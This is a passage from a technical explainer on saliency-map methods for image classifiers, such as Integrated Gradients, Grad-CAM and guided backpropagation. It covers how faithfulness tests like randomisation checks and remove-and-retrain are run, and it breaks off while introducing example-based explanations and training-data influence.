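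The conventional black baseline suits some images better than others. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) compared several baselines by how well the maps located objects that people had marked. It measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pixel on the object ranks above one off it, so guessing scores 0.5. For a network trained on ImageNet, the AUC was 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 with the average of black and white, and 0.689 with the average of two random baselines. The order was reversed for retinal photographs, where black scored 0.833 and the random baselines 0.791.

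### Which path

The path also affects how credit is divided among the pixels, though not the total. Let a score be the product of two pixels, $S = ab$, and let both change from 0 to 1. On the straight line, each pixel gets a credit of 0.5. If $a$ changes first, the score stays at zero until $b$ starts to change, so $b$ gets the full credit of 1.

Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that the straight path from black to the photograph is one source of the speckle in Integrated Gradients. In one of their examples, the score stopped changing about 30% of the way along the path, but the gradients stayed large for the rest of it. Because the pixel values must add up to the change in score, positive values from that stretch had to offset negative ones at other pixels. Each pixel's gradients tended to be similar at different points on the path, so they did not cancel out, and irrelevant pixels built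 up sizeable values.

Guided Integrated Gradients determines the path step by step. At each step, it finds the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives and moves only those towards their values in the photograph, repeating until every pixel has reached its value. Completeness still holds, but linearity is no longer guaranteed because the path depends on the network, and two networks combined may follow a path that neither would follow alone.

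A path that wanders far from the straight line can pass through very unnatural images. To limit this, the researchers can force it back to the line at regular points, which they call anchors. These are their AUC scores with a black baseline:

| | ImageNet, Inception network | Open Images, ResNet | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Plain gradient map | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
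| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |

The adaptive path clearly helped on ordinary photographs. On retinal photographs it needed the anchors, and without them it did worse than an edge detector, which ignores the classifier. The edge detector also beat Integrated Gradients on Open Images and came close to it on ImageNet, so a moderately good score for locating objects is weak evidence that a map reflects the classifier.

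Kapishnikov and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on marked objects. They followed 10,000 random loops, each beginning and ending at the same photograph, and argued that every pixel's value over a loop should be zero. The guided method's squared error was between a fifth and just over a quarter of that of Integrated Gradients. But the guided method is designed to move pixels while their derivatives are small, so it would probably do well on this test even if its maps were no more faithful.

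### Grad-CAM: the same multiplication at a deep layer

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the multiplication to the network's last convolutional layer. This layer consists of many feature maps, each a small grid that records how strongly one learned feature, perhaps feathers or a beak, is present at each place. The method has five steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer.
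2. Backpropagate the class score to this layer and stop there.
3. Average the gradient over each feature map to get a single weight for it.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Replace negative values with zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

In symbols, with $Z$ the number of cells in a feature map,

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

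For example, suppose that there are two feature maps with weights 0.5 and −0.25:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - 0.25\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.5 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

After the ReLU, only the top left cell is bright. The cells on the right lowered the score, and Selvaraju and colleagues expect such cells to belong mostly to other classes. Leaving out the ReLU raised the error in locating ImageNet objects from 59.65% to 74.98%.

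Some networks average each feature map and compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Everything after the last convolutional layer is then linear, so before the ReLU, each cell's value in the Grad-CAM map is exactly its contribution to the class score, apart from any constant. CAM, an older method that works only for such networks, gives the same picture. Grad-CAM extends CAM to networks with more complicated final layers, where the values only approximate each cell's contribution.

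The approximation can go wrong because step 3 discards the gradient's location, so only the activations determine where each feature brightens the map. Suppose a feather detector responds equally to a bird and to a feather cushion, but the class score depends only on the response at the bird. The gradient is 1 at the bird's cell and 0 at the cushion's. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the same positive average, so the cushion is as bright as the bird.

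### A coarse map, not a pixel-gradient map

A Grad-CAM map has only as many values as a feature map has cells. If the last convolutional layer has a 7 × 7 grid and the photograph is 224 pixels square, the map has 49 values, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. A bird's eye ten pixels across would fill about a tenth of one cell, so Grad-CAM could not distinguish it from the feathers around it. Selvaraju and colleagues used networks with 14 × 14 grids, where each cell was 16 pixels square, and their maps still missed the thin frames of bicycles.

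The smooth blobs in published pictures come from interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells to enlarge the grid and adds no information. The value of a cell in a deep layer can also depend on pixels well outside the square it covers in the picture, because each convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions.

Grad-CAM uses gradients, but not with respect to the pixels. It therefore avoids most of the speckle and checkerboard patterns that arise as gradients pass back through the earlier layers, but it cannot show fine detail. Many studies comparing saliency maps with example-based explanations used Grad-CAM rather than the plain gradient map. If participants in those studies did poorly with a heatmap, pixel-level noise was not the reason, and they might have done better or worse with a sharper pixel-gradient map.

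Coarse maps are good at separating objects. With the same VGG16 network, Grad-CAM had a top-1 localisation error of 56.51%, compared with 61.12% for the plain gradient map combined with colour segmentation. Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness. It shows that the feature maps still contained evidence for the animals, but these maps don't explain why the network chose "airliner".

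### Grad-CAM++

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) noticed that Grad-CAM often highlights only one of several objects of the same class, or only part of a single object. They explain this with three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which 15, 4 and 2 cells are active. If the gradient is 1 at active cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The largest object then appears 7.5 times as bright as the smallest, just because it covers more cells.

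Grad-CAM++ keeps only positive gradients and gives each cell its own coefficient $a_{ij}^k$ before adding them up:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^k\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right), \qquad Y_c = e^{S_c}$$

In the illustration, Chattopadhyay and colleagues choose coefficients that make all three weights equal to 1. The formula they derive for real ReLU networks is less drastic. Writing $g$ for the gradient of $S_c$ at a cell, it simplifies, wherever $g$ is not zero, to

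$$a_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{2 + g\sum_{l,m} A_{lm}^k}$$

If active cells have a value of 1, this gives the three feature maps relative weights of about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5. The smallest object is still dimmer than the largest, but by less than a factor of two.

The correction also depends on the size of the gradients. When $g$ times the sum of the activations is much smaller than 2, every coefficient is close to one half, and a constant factor makes no difference to the picture. The result is Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed, and *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that Grad-CAM++ amounts to no more than this simpler method. The paper also objects that the derivation treats the coefficients as constants even though they depend on the activations. Including that dependence adds a term to the equation.

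Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ by multiplying each ImageNet photograph by its heatmap, which darkened regions with low heatmap values, and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell. It fell by an average of 36.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% with Grad-CAM. However, Grad-CAM++ tends to highlight larger areas, and a map that highlighted everything would cause no fall. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, confidence again fell less with Grad-CAM++, but it rose for more images with Grad-CAM (21.4%) than with Grad-CAM++ (19.0%).

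### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a map that separates classes and also shows fine detail. Their method, Guided Grad-CAM, enlarges the coarse Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map. A pixel with a value of 0.9 in the guided map becomes 0.72 where the coarse map is 0.8, and 0.045 where the coarse map is 0.05. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" shows the cat in fine detail and almost none of the dog.

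The guided map hardly changes with the class, so almost all the information about the class in this drawing comes from the coarse map. Within a bright region, the stripes stand out because they stand out in the guided map, and they would look much the same if the classifier had relied on the shape of the cat's head. The researchers interpret the stripes, ears and eyes as features that matter for the label "tiger cat", but the drawing doesn't show which of these details the classifier used.

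A comparison with occlusion supports this reading. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how the class score changed, and correlated the changes with each map. The rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Adding the fine detail of guided backpropagation to Grad-CAM barely raised the correlation, although covering whole patches is too coarse a test to show much benefit from fine detail.

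## Whether sharper maps are more faithful to the classifier

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained classifier relies on, so researchers have no correct map to compare a saliency map with and must test it indirectly. They can damage the classifier and see whether the map changes, remove the pixels the map ranks highest and see whether the classifier gets worse, or alter the image imperceptibly and see whether the map stays the same. Sharper maps do better than the plain gradient map on some of these tests and worse on others, partly because the tests are flawed.

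### Randomising the classifier

An edge detector can draw a neat outline of a bird without using a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports that some saliency maps look strikingly similar to such outlines, and proposes two checks for whether a map depends on the classifier at all.

The first check replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers in steps, from the output layer down to the input, and computes a new map after each step. Inception v3 took 17 steps. If the map stays the same as the trained weights are replaced, it cannot help anyone find faults in the trained network.

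In the second check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should look different from those of the network that learned the true labels. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses gave the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map could not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

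Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in several ways. They computed the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how the maps rank the pixels, both with and without the signs of the values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

They concluded that the plain gradient map and Grad-CAM pass both checks, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. The guided maps hardly changed, whichever layers the researchers randomised. This agrees with the image-recovery argument, under which even random weights should produce a recognisable picture.

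The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on the measure. The outline of the bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized. The rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but the correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. For example, maps with the values 0, 0, 3, −2 and 0, 0, −3, 2 are exact opposites, but their absolute values are identical. The outline survives because these methods multiply by pixel values, so a black pixel stays at zero whatever the gradient is.

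SmoothGrad's map changes a good deal under randomisation. However, it turns into something like a noisy edge detector rather than into noise (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

Even an exact gradient can trace edges in a network that has learned nothing. Take a row of six pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and let the score be

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathrm{ReLU}(x_{i+1} - x_i + 0.5)$$

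Each pixel inside the row appears in two neighbouring units, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Where both units are on, the two derivatives cancel. Only the unit that spans the edge is off, so the gradient is 1 at the pixel on one side of the edge, −1 at the pixel on the other, and zero elsewhere apart from the ends of the row. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same behaviour for a single convolutional layer and suggest that it may also occur in deeper networks.

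### How the check can mislead

The choice of similarity measure affects more than the treatment of signs. Measured by SSIM, the Grad-CAM maps of Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the guided maps did, but Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM passed and the guided method failed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that SSIM also rewards noise. For patches from two maps $A$ and $B$, the index is the product of two factors. One compares the average values of the patches, and the other compares their patterns:

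$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and this factor is close to zero. A program that ignored the classifier and printed fresh random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. The plain gradient map resembles noise, so it has an advantage over cleaner maps that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

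Their other objection is that randomising the top layers first leaves the trained lower layers working. If those lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a bound for a unit with random weights that receives two groups of activations. If the groups are equally large and one is at least ten times as strong, the bound puts the chance that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong one at about 3%.

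Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more information when a layer is randomised. The researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, and the map they tested barely changed. The network's 1,000 class scores also still correlated clearly with the original ones, so a complete change in the map would have misrepresented the network.

These objections matter most when researchers use the check to rank methods. Binder and colleagues accept it as a pass-or-fail test but not as a measure of how good a passing method is. They also ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-ranked patches with blurred copies and tracking the fall in the classifier's output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient map, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. This is good evidence for it, but a map of outlines might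 do well on this test simply because objects tend to have more edges than their backgrounds.

How researchers process the maps and randomise the weights can also change whether a method passes the test. Binder and colleagues note that Sundararajan and Taly found that Integrated Gradients passes when the comparison keeps the signs of the map's values. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends on how the random weights are drawn. In its experiments, the maps from every method that doesn't modify the backward pass changed when the weights were randomised.

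### When the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the usual test images make the check unfair. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may well respond to the digit, as a trained network should. The two networks' maps then look alike even if the method is perfectly faithful.

They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps differ. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and an added shape, and one network learned to name the digit and another the shape. They also built pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon. The classes were split into two groups and the label always came from the first, so only the espresso mattered here.

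Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet18 on the pairs, and it reached an accuracy of about 77%. In their example maps, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso. With random weights, or with a pretrained network that had not learned the new task, both methods highlighted both photographs. They conclude that the check gives no reason to prefer one method over the other. Their evidence is selected pictures rather than measurements, though the pictures show a large difference.

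This result is compatible with the finding by Sixt and colleagues that guided maps barely change from one class to another. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks with different weights, while Sixt and colleagues kept the weights and switched the class score. A guided map can leave out the baboon if the trained layers do not respond to baboons, and still look the same for "espresso" as for "banana". Such a map depends on the network but poorly explains why the network predicted one class over another.

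### Repairing the randomisation check

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the bias towards noise with their Smooth test. It randomises the network from the bottom up and averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. Averaging made the two networks' maps considerably more similar for gradient methods, which counts against those methods, but hardly affected guided backpropagation. The widest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18.

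Their Efficient test abandons pairwise comparison. A fully random network has no clear reason for its output, so a faithful map should become more disordered. The test sorts the values of each map into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative rise

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the map of the trained network and $\hat{e}$ the map of the random one. An increase in entropy from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. A program that prints random numbers scores about zero, because its maps are equally disordered both times.

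With this test, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient map and SmoothGrad, reversing the original ranking. This does not settle which ranking is right, because a plain gradient map starts out disordered and may have little room to become more so. That would put it at a disadvantage, just as SSIM gave it an advantage. In some settings, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below random numbers, though by small margins.

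Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are by checking whether scores and rankings stay stable under minor disturbances and change under severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test and both repairs scored between 0.52 and 0.74, depending on the dataset and the methods compared. The repairs usually scored higher than the original, but often by less than the spread between runs. Every saliency method's maps changed to some degree when the network was randomized, so all the methods, including guided backpropagation, passed the pass-or-fail form of the check.

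Passing the randomisation check is weak evidence that a map is faithful to the classifier. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the original check to a transformer designed to be interpretable, found that its maps changed a lot when its weights were randomised, and inferred that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The change shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and maps of random numbers would have changed just as much.

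### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

Deletion and insertion tests remove or add pixels in the order of importance the map gives them. They come closer to measuring what most users want to know.

The trouble is that a photograph full of grey holes looks like nothing in the training data, so the classifier may fail because the picture is strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour:

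| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, same network | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, new network trained on such images | 63.53% |

The original network lost 76 points, but the retrained network lost only 13. Most of the drop in an ordinary deletion test may therefore occur because the images look unfamiliar rather than because information is missing.

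Their remedy, remove-and-retrain, works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The better the map, the further accuracy should fall.

The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and a ranking that was exactly backwards. Without retraining, accuracy fell early as features were removed, as it would have with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and only the four informative ones remained.

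On ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101, Hooker and colleagues compared each method with a random ranking and an edge filter. These are their main findings:

- The plain gradient map, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking.
- SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies, did worse than a single map, although it takes 15 times as much computation.
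- Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad were far better than both a random ranking and the single maps they build on.

In the retraining experiment by Kim and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the plain gradient also did no better than a random ranking at finding the most important pixels.

The success of the squared and variance versions is more surprising, because both give more weight to pixels whose gradient is unstable. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Seo and colleagues, according to which VarGrad depends on higher derivatives, which describe how the score bends, and not on the gradient itself. If the test is sound, sharp bends in the score identify useful pixels better than steep slopes do. Hooker and colleagues also report that the open-source code for SmoothGrad squares the gradients by default, although this step is not in the original paper. Two papers that name SmoothGrad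 as their method may therefore have used methods at opposite ends of this benchmark.

### What retraining gets wrong

The new networks can rely on different features from the classifier that the map explains. Suppose each X-ray has a hospital tag in two corners and the original classifier relies on the left one. A faithful map highlights the left tag, but when that tag is removed, a new network can learn from the right one without losing accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem and remove pixels in several stages partly so that a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal it.

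The shape of the removed area also affects the score. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can guess a single missing pixel from those around it but not a missing patch. Using a speckled map removes scattered pixels, much as a random ranking does, so the map may score about the same as a random ranking even if every bright pixel mattered. The grey pixels can also contain information. If a map traces the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a grey outline that the new network can learn to recognise.

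*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) provides evidence that a map's smoothness affects its score in retraining tests. In its CIFAR-10 retraining experiment, when Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone. Four other methods, including Grad-CAM, did much better. Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method, and the paper suggests that the smoothness of Grad-CAM's maps may be the reason. Blurring the proposed method's maps removed Grad-CAM's lead. Blurring adds no information about the classifier, so at least that part of the score came from the map's appearance.

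*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) therefore warns against ranking methods by this score alone. It recommends also reporting each map's total variation, which shows how speckled the map is. The paper adds that the underlying problem affects other tests that alter the image, so returning to ordinary deletion would not avoid it.

### Removal without strange images

Vision transformers let researchers remove part of an image more cleanly, without painting over it in an artificial colour. These models cut the image into patches and, in each layer, update every patch with information from the others. Attention masking excludes the removed patches from this exchange.

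Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, used this in a study of a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They deleted patches from 116 test scans in order of importance and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. For comparison, they also painted the patches black or white, with values outside the range found in the scans, or used the lowest value in each scan. The table shows some of the methods:

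| | Black | Lowest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradient over each feature map. With black patches, all the methods scored about the same as a random ranking, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. But HiResCAM was clearly better than random with attention masking. A researcher who tried only black patches might have concluded that none of the maps was informative.

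The top two methods in this table are the same in every column, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error, although Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of the methods changes with the type of removal. The lead over a random ranking changes much more. This makes it easier to reconcile their study with *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten saliency methods on four network architectures and found consistent trends whether it used black pixels, blur or noise.

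The MRI study did not include pixel-gradient maps, so it cannot show whether sharpening them helps on a transformer, and its classifier was right only 57% of the time. It does show how much of a good score can come from class information. When the researchers averaged the Grad-CAM maps of the three classes into one, the deletion score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the score of a random ranking.

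A standard deletion test can miss this because it follows the score of a single class. Elisha and colleagues point out that users often want to know why the classifier chose one class rather than another, such as a husky rather than a shih-tzu. One of their new measures takes a map of the evidence for class $B$ over class $A$, removes the pixels it ranks highest, and follows the difference between the two probabilities:

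$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\alpha}\left[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\right]$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the image without the top fraction $\alpha$ of its pixels. For the bee eater that a classifier mistook for a lorikeet, a good map of "lorikeet rather than bee eater" would mark pixels whose removal makes "bee eater" win. A map that outlines the whole bird could do well on ordinary deletion and fail here, because removing the bird lowers both probabilities.

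### Changes that should not matter

Several groups have shown that an invisible change to an image can completely change its saliency map. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, such manipulation can produce almost any map with a negligible effect on the prediction. This is partly because a ReLU network's gradient has jumps that an attacker can exploit with changes too small to see.

The plain gradient map is still faithful in a strict sense after the attack, because it is the exact gradient at the altered image. But the attack shows that one map does not always explain the prediction for other images that look the same. Bykov and colleagues measured that averaging over noisy copies of an image makes maps more stable, but a map can easily be stable without being faithful. For example, an edge detector's output also hardly changes when the image is altered invisibly, even though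 it doesn't use the classifier at all.

Kindermans and colleagues proposed a different test, which Hooker and colleagues describe as checking whether factors that do not affect the decision can change the explanation. One such factor is a constant added to every pixel. Suppose a network takes one-pixel images and computes $S = 2x$, where $x$ is the pixel value it receives. A second network receives the same images with 1 added to the pixel and computes $S = 2x - 2$. If the original pixel is 0.3, the second network receives 1.3, and both scores are 0.6. The two networks agree on every other image too.

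The gradient is 2 in both networks, so the plain gradient map and SmoothGrad are the same for both. Gradient × input gives 0.6 for the first network and 2.6 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives the same two values with a baseline of zero, but it gives 0.6 for both networks if the user shifts the baseline from 0 to 1 along with the images. To get this consistent result, the user has to know which value in the shifted images corresponds to zero in the originals.

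### What no map of this kind can guarantee

Different methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. It also cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that some disagreement is unavoidable.

The theorem applies only to methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does, and to sufficiently rich sets of possible classifiers, such as neural networks. In the worst case, a user of such a method's map can then do no better than guess how the classifier would respond to certain changes in the image.

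Two one-pixel scores illustrate the problem:

$$S_1(x) = x, \qquad S_2(x) = 3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.25)$$

Both $S_1$ and $S_2$ are 0 for a black pixel and 0.5 for a pixel of brightness 0.5. Any method that satisfies completeness with a black baseline must therefore give the brighter pixel a value of 0.5 in both cases. But brightening that pixel slightly raises $S_1$ and lowers $S_2$, so nobody can tell from the value whether the change will raise or lower the score. With more pixels, completeness fixes only the sum of their values, and the theorem also needs linearity.

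The plain gradient is 1 for the first score and −1 for the second, so it answers this question correctly. It does not satisfy completeness, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem shows that the axioms of Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee a correct answer to a question about local changes, although the method can still be useful. It is safer to test the effect of a brighter pixel by changing the pixel and running the classifier again.

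### How the sharpening methods compare

The table shows the results for randomised weights, removal followed by retraining, and a constant shift of the pixel values. The last column assumes that the second network compensates for the shift in its first layer, so all later numbers stay the same.

| Method | Random weights | Removal and retraining | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient map | Changes | No better than random | No change |
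| SmoothGrad | Changes, but keeps edges | Worse than the plain gradient | No change |
| Squared SmoothGrad | – | Far better than random | No change |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely changes on standard photographs | No better than random | No change |
| Rectified gradients | Barely changes | Slightly better than random on CIFAR-10 | Changes |
| Gradient × input | Signs change, outline stays | Slightly better than random on CIFAR-10 | Changes |
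| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline stays | No better than random | Changes unless the baseline shifts too |
| Grad-CAM | Changes, though not by SSIM | Good on CIFAR-10 | No change |

The sharpest maps do not score best on tests of faithfulness to the classifier. Guided backpropagation and rectified gradients draw the sharpest outlines, but their maps hardly depend on the class score. Squared SmoothGrad scores highest among the pixel-gradient methods, though in a test that may favour compact maps. Grad-CAM, which produces the coarsest maps, does well by most measures.

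The plain gradient map looks worst, but it shows exactly how the score responds to tiny changes in the image. Its poor removal results suggest that this is usually not what people mean when they ask which part of a photograph mattered. Some of the alternatives are probably more faithful for that purpose because of what they compute, but a clean picture is not evidence of faithfulness.

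## How example-based explanations choose their images

An example-based explanation needs a rule for choosing a few training images out of perhaps a million. Nearest-neighbour methods choose the images most similar to the input in feature space, and influence methods choose those with the largest effect on the prediction. A prototype network is a classifier that compares parts of the input with parts of training images, and its explanation shows the parts that matched. These rules can select entirely different images for the same input.

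### Nearest neighbours in feature space

Nearest-neighbour retrieval takes four steps:

1. Pass every training image through the trained network.
2. Store the activations of one layer as a list of numbers for each image.
3. Pass the new image through the network and read off the same layer.
4. Return the training images whose lists are closest to the new one.

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, use the last convolutional layer in their retrieval tool, ExMatchina, and measure closeness by cosine similarity:

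$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of activations have the same proportions, however strong the activations are. Euclidean distance, the more usual choice for nearest neighbours, also depends on their strength. The dot product is the numerator of the cosine similarity formula.

Suppose the layer has three features and the new image has the activations (3, 4, 0). The measures then disagree about which of three training images is closest:

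| Candidate | Activations | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 8, 1) | **0.995** | 5.10 | 50 |
| B | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 | **1.41** | 24 |
| C | (0, 20, 60) | 0.25 | 62.2 | **80** |

Cosine similarity picks image A, which has almost the same mix of features as the new image at twice the strength. Euclidean distance picks B, where each activation is within 1 of the new image's. The dot product picks C, which has little in common with the new image but very strong activations. The explanation therefore depends on the measure, and a user who sees only the photographs can't tell which measure was used.

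The choice of layer also affects how much the retrieved examples depend on what the model has learned. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) ranked training examples once with a trained model and once with a randomly initialised one. With cosine similarity or Euclidean distance on the last hidden layer, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated, so the retrieval depended on training. With all the hidden layers combined, the rankings stayed strongly correlated on some datasets, probably because early layers stay close to the raw pixels.

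A nearest-neighbour explanation can show that the network represents two images similarly at one layer, but not that the retrieved training image affected the prediction. The same search would work just as well on photographs taken after training, which cannot have changed the network's weights.

### Estimating the effect of one training image

The direct way to measure a training image's effect on a prediction is to delete the image, retrain the network and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for every image in ImageNet would take more than a million training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the change without retraining by using influence functions, a technique from statistics.

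Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss, which measures how wrong a network with weights $\theta$ is about the labelled image $z$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights and $n$ the number of training images. Removing a training image $z$ changes the loss on a test image by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

These gradients are with respect to the weights, not the pixels. Reading the formula from right to left:

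- $\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$ is how the training image's loss depends on each weight. It is close to zero for an image the network already classifies confidently and correctly, so such an image has little influence.
- $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how firmly the training data hold the weights in place. Multiplying by its inverse gives the direction and relative size of the change in the weights.
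- $\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$ translates that change into a change in the test image's loss.
- The factor $1/n$ appears because each image contributes one part in $n$ to the average loss.

A positive result means that the prediction would get worse without the training image, so the image helped.

For example, suppose a model with a single weight learns the average of 100 training values by minimising half the squared error, and the average is 3. The loss gradient is −3 for a training value of 6 and −2 for a test value of 5, and the Hessian is 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 6 from the training set raises the test loss by 0.06. The true rise, found by averaging the other 99 values, is 0.061.

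A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, too many to invert directly. Koh and Liang therefore approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and the test gradient without writing out the Hessian. They do this once for each test image, then multiply the result by each training image's gradient.

The training images that most help a network classify an image can look very different from it. In one of their experiments, they retrained only the last layer of Inception v3 to tell dogs from fish, then looked for the training images that had most helped it classify a photograph of a fish. Some of the most helpful were images of dogs, which a nearest-neighbour search would have missed because they differed greatly from the fish, both in appearance and in the network's internal representation. Presumably, they helped by serving as examples of what is not a fish.

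### Comparing training and test gradients

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by going back over the training process. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the loss on a few images, and this also changes the loss on the test image. Their method, TracIn, credits that change to the images used in the step. Replaying every step would take too long, so in practice they use $k$ checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training:

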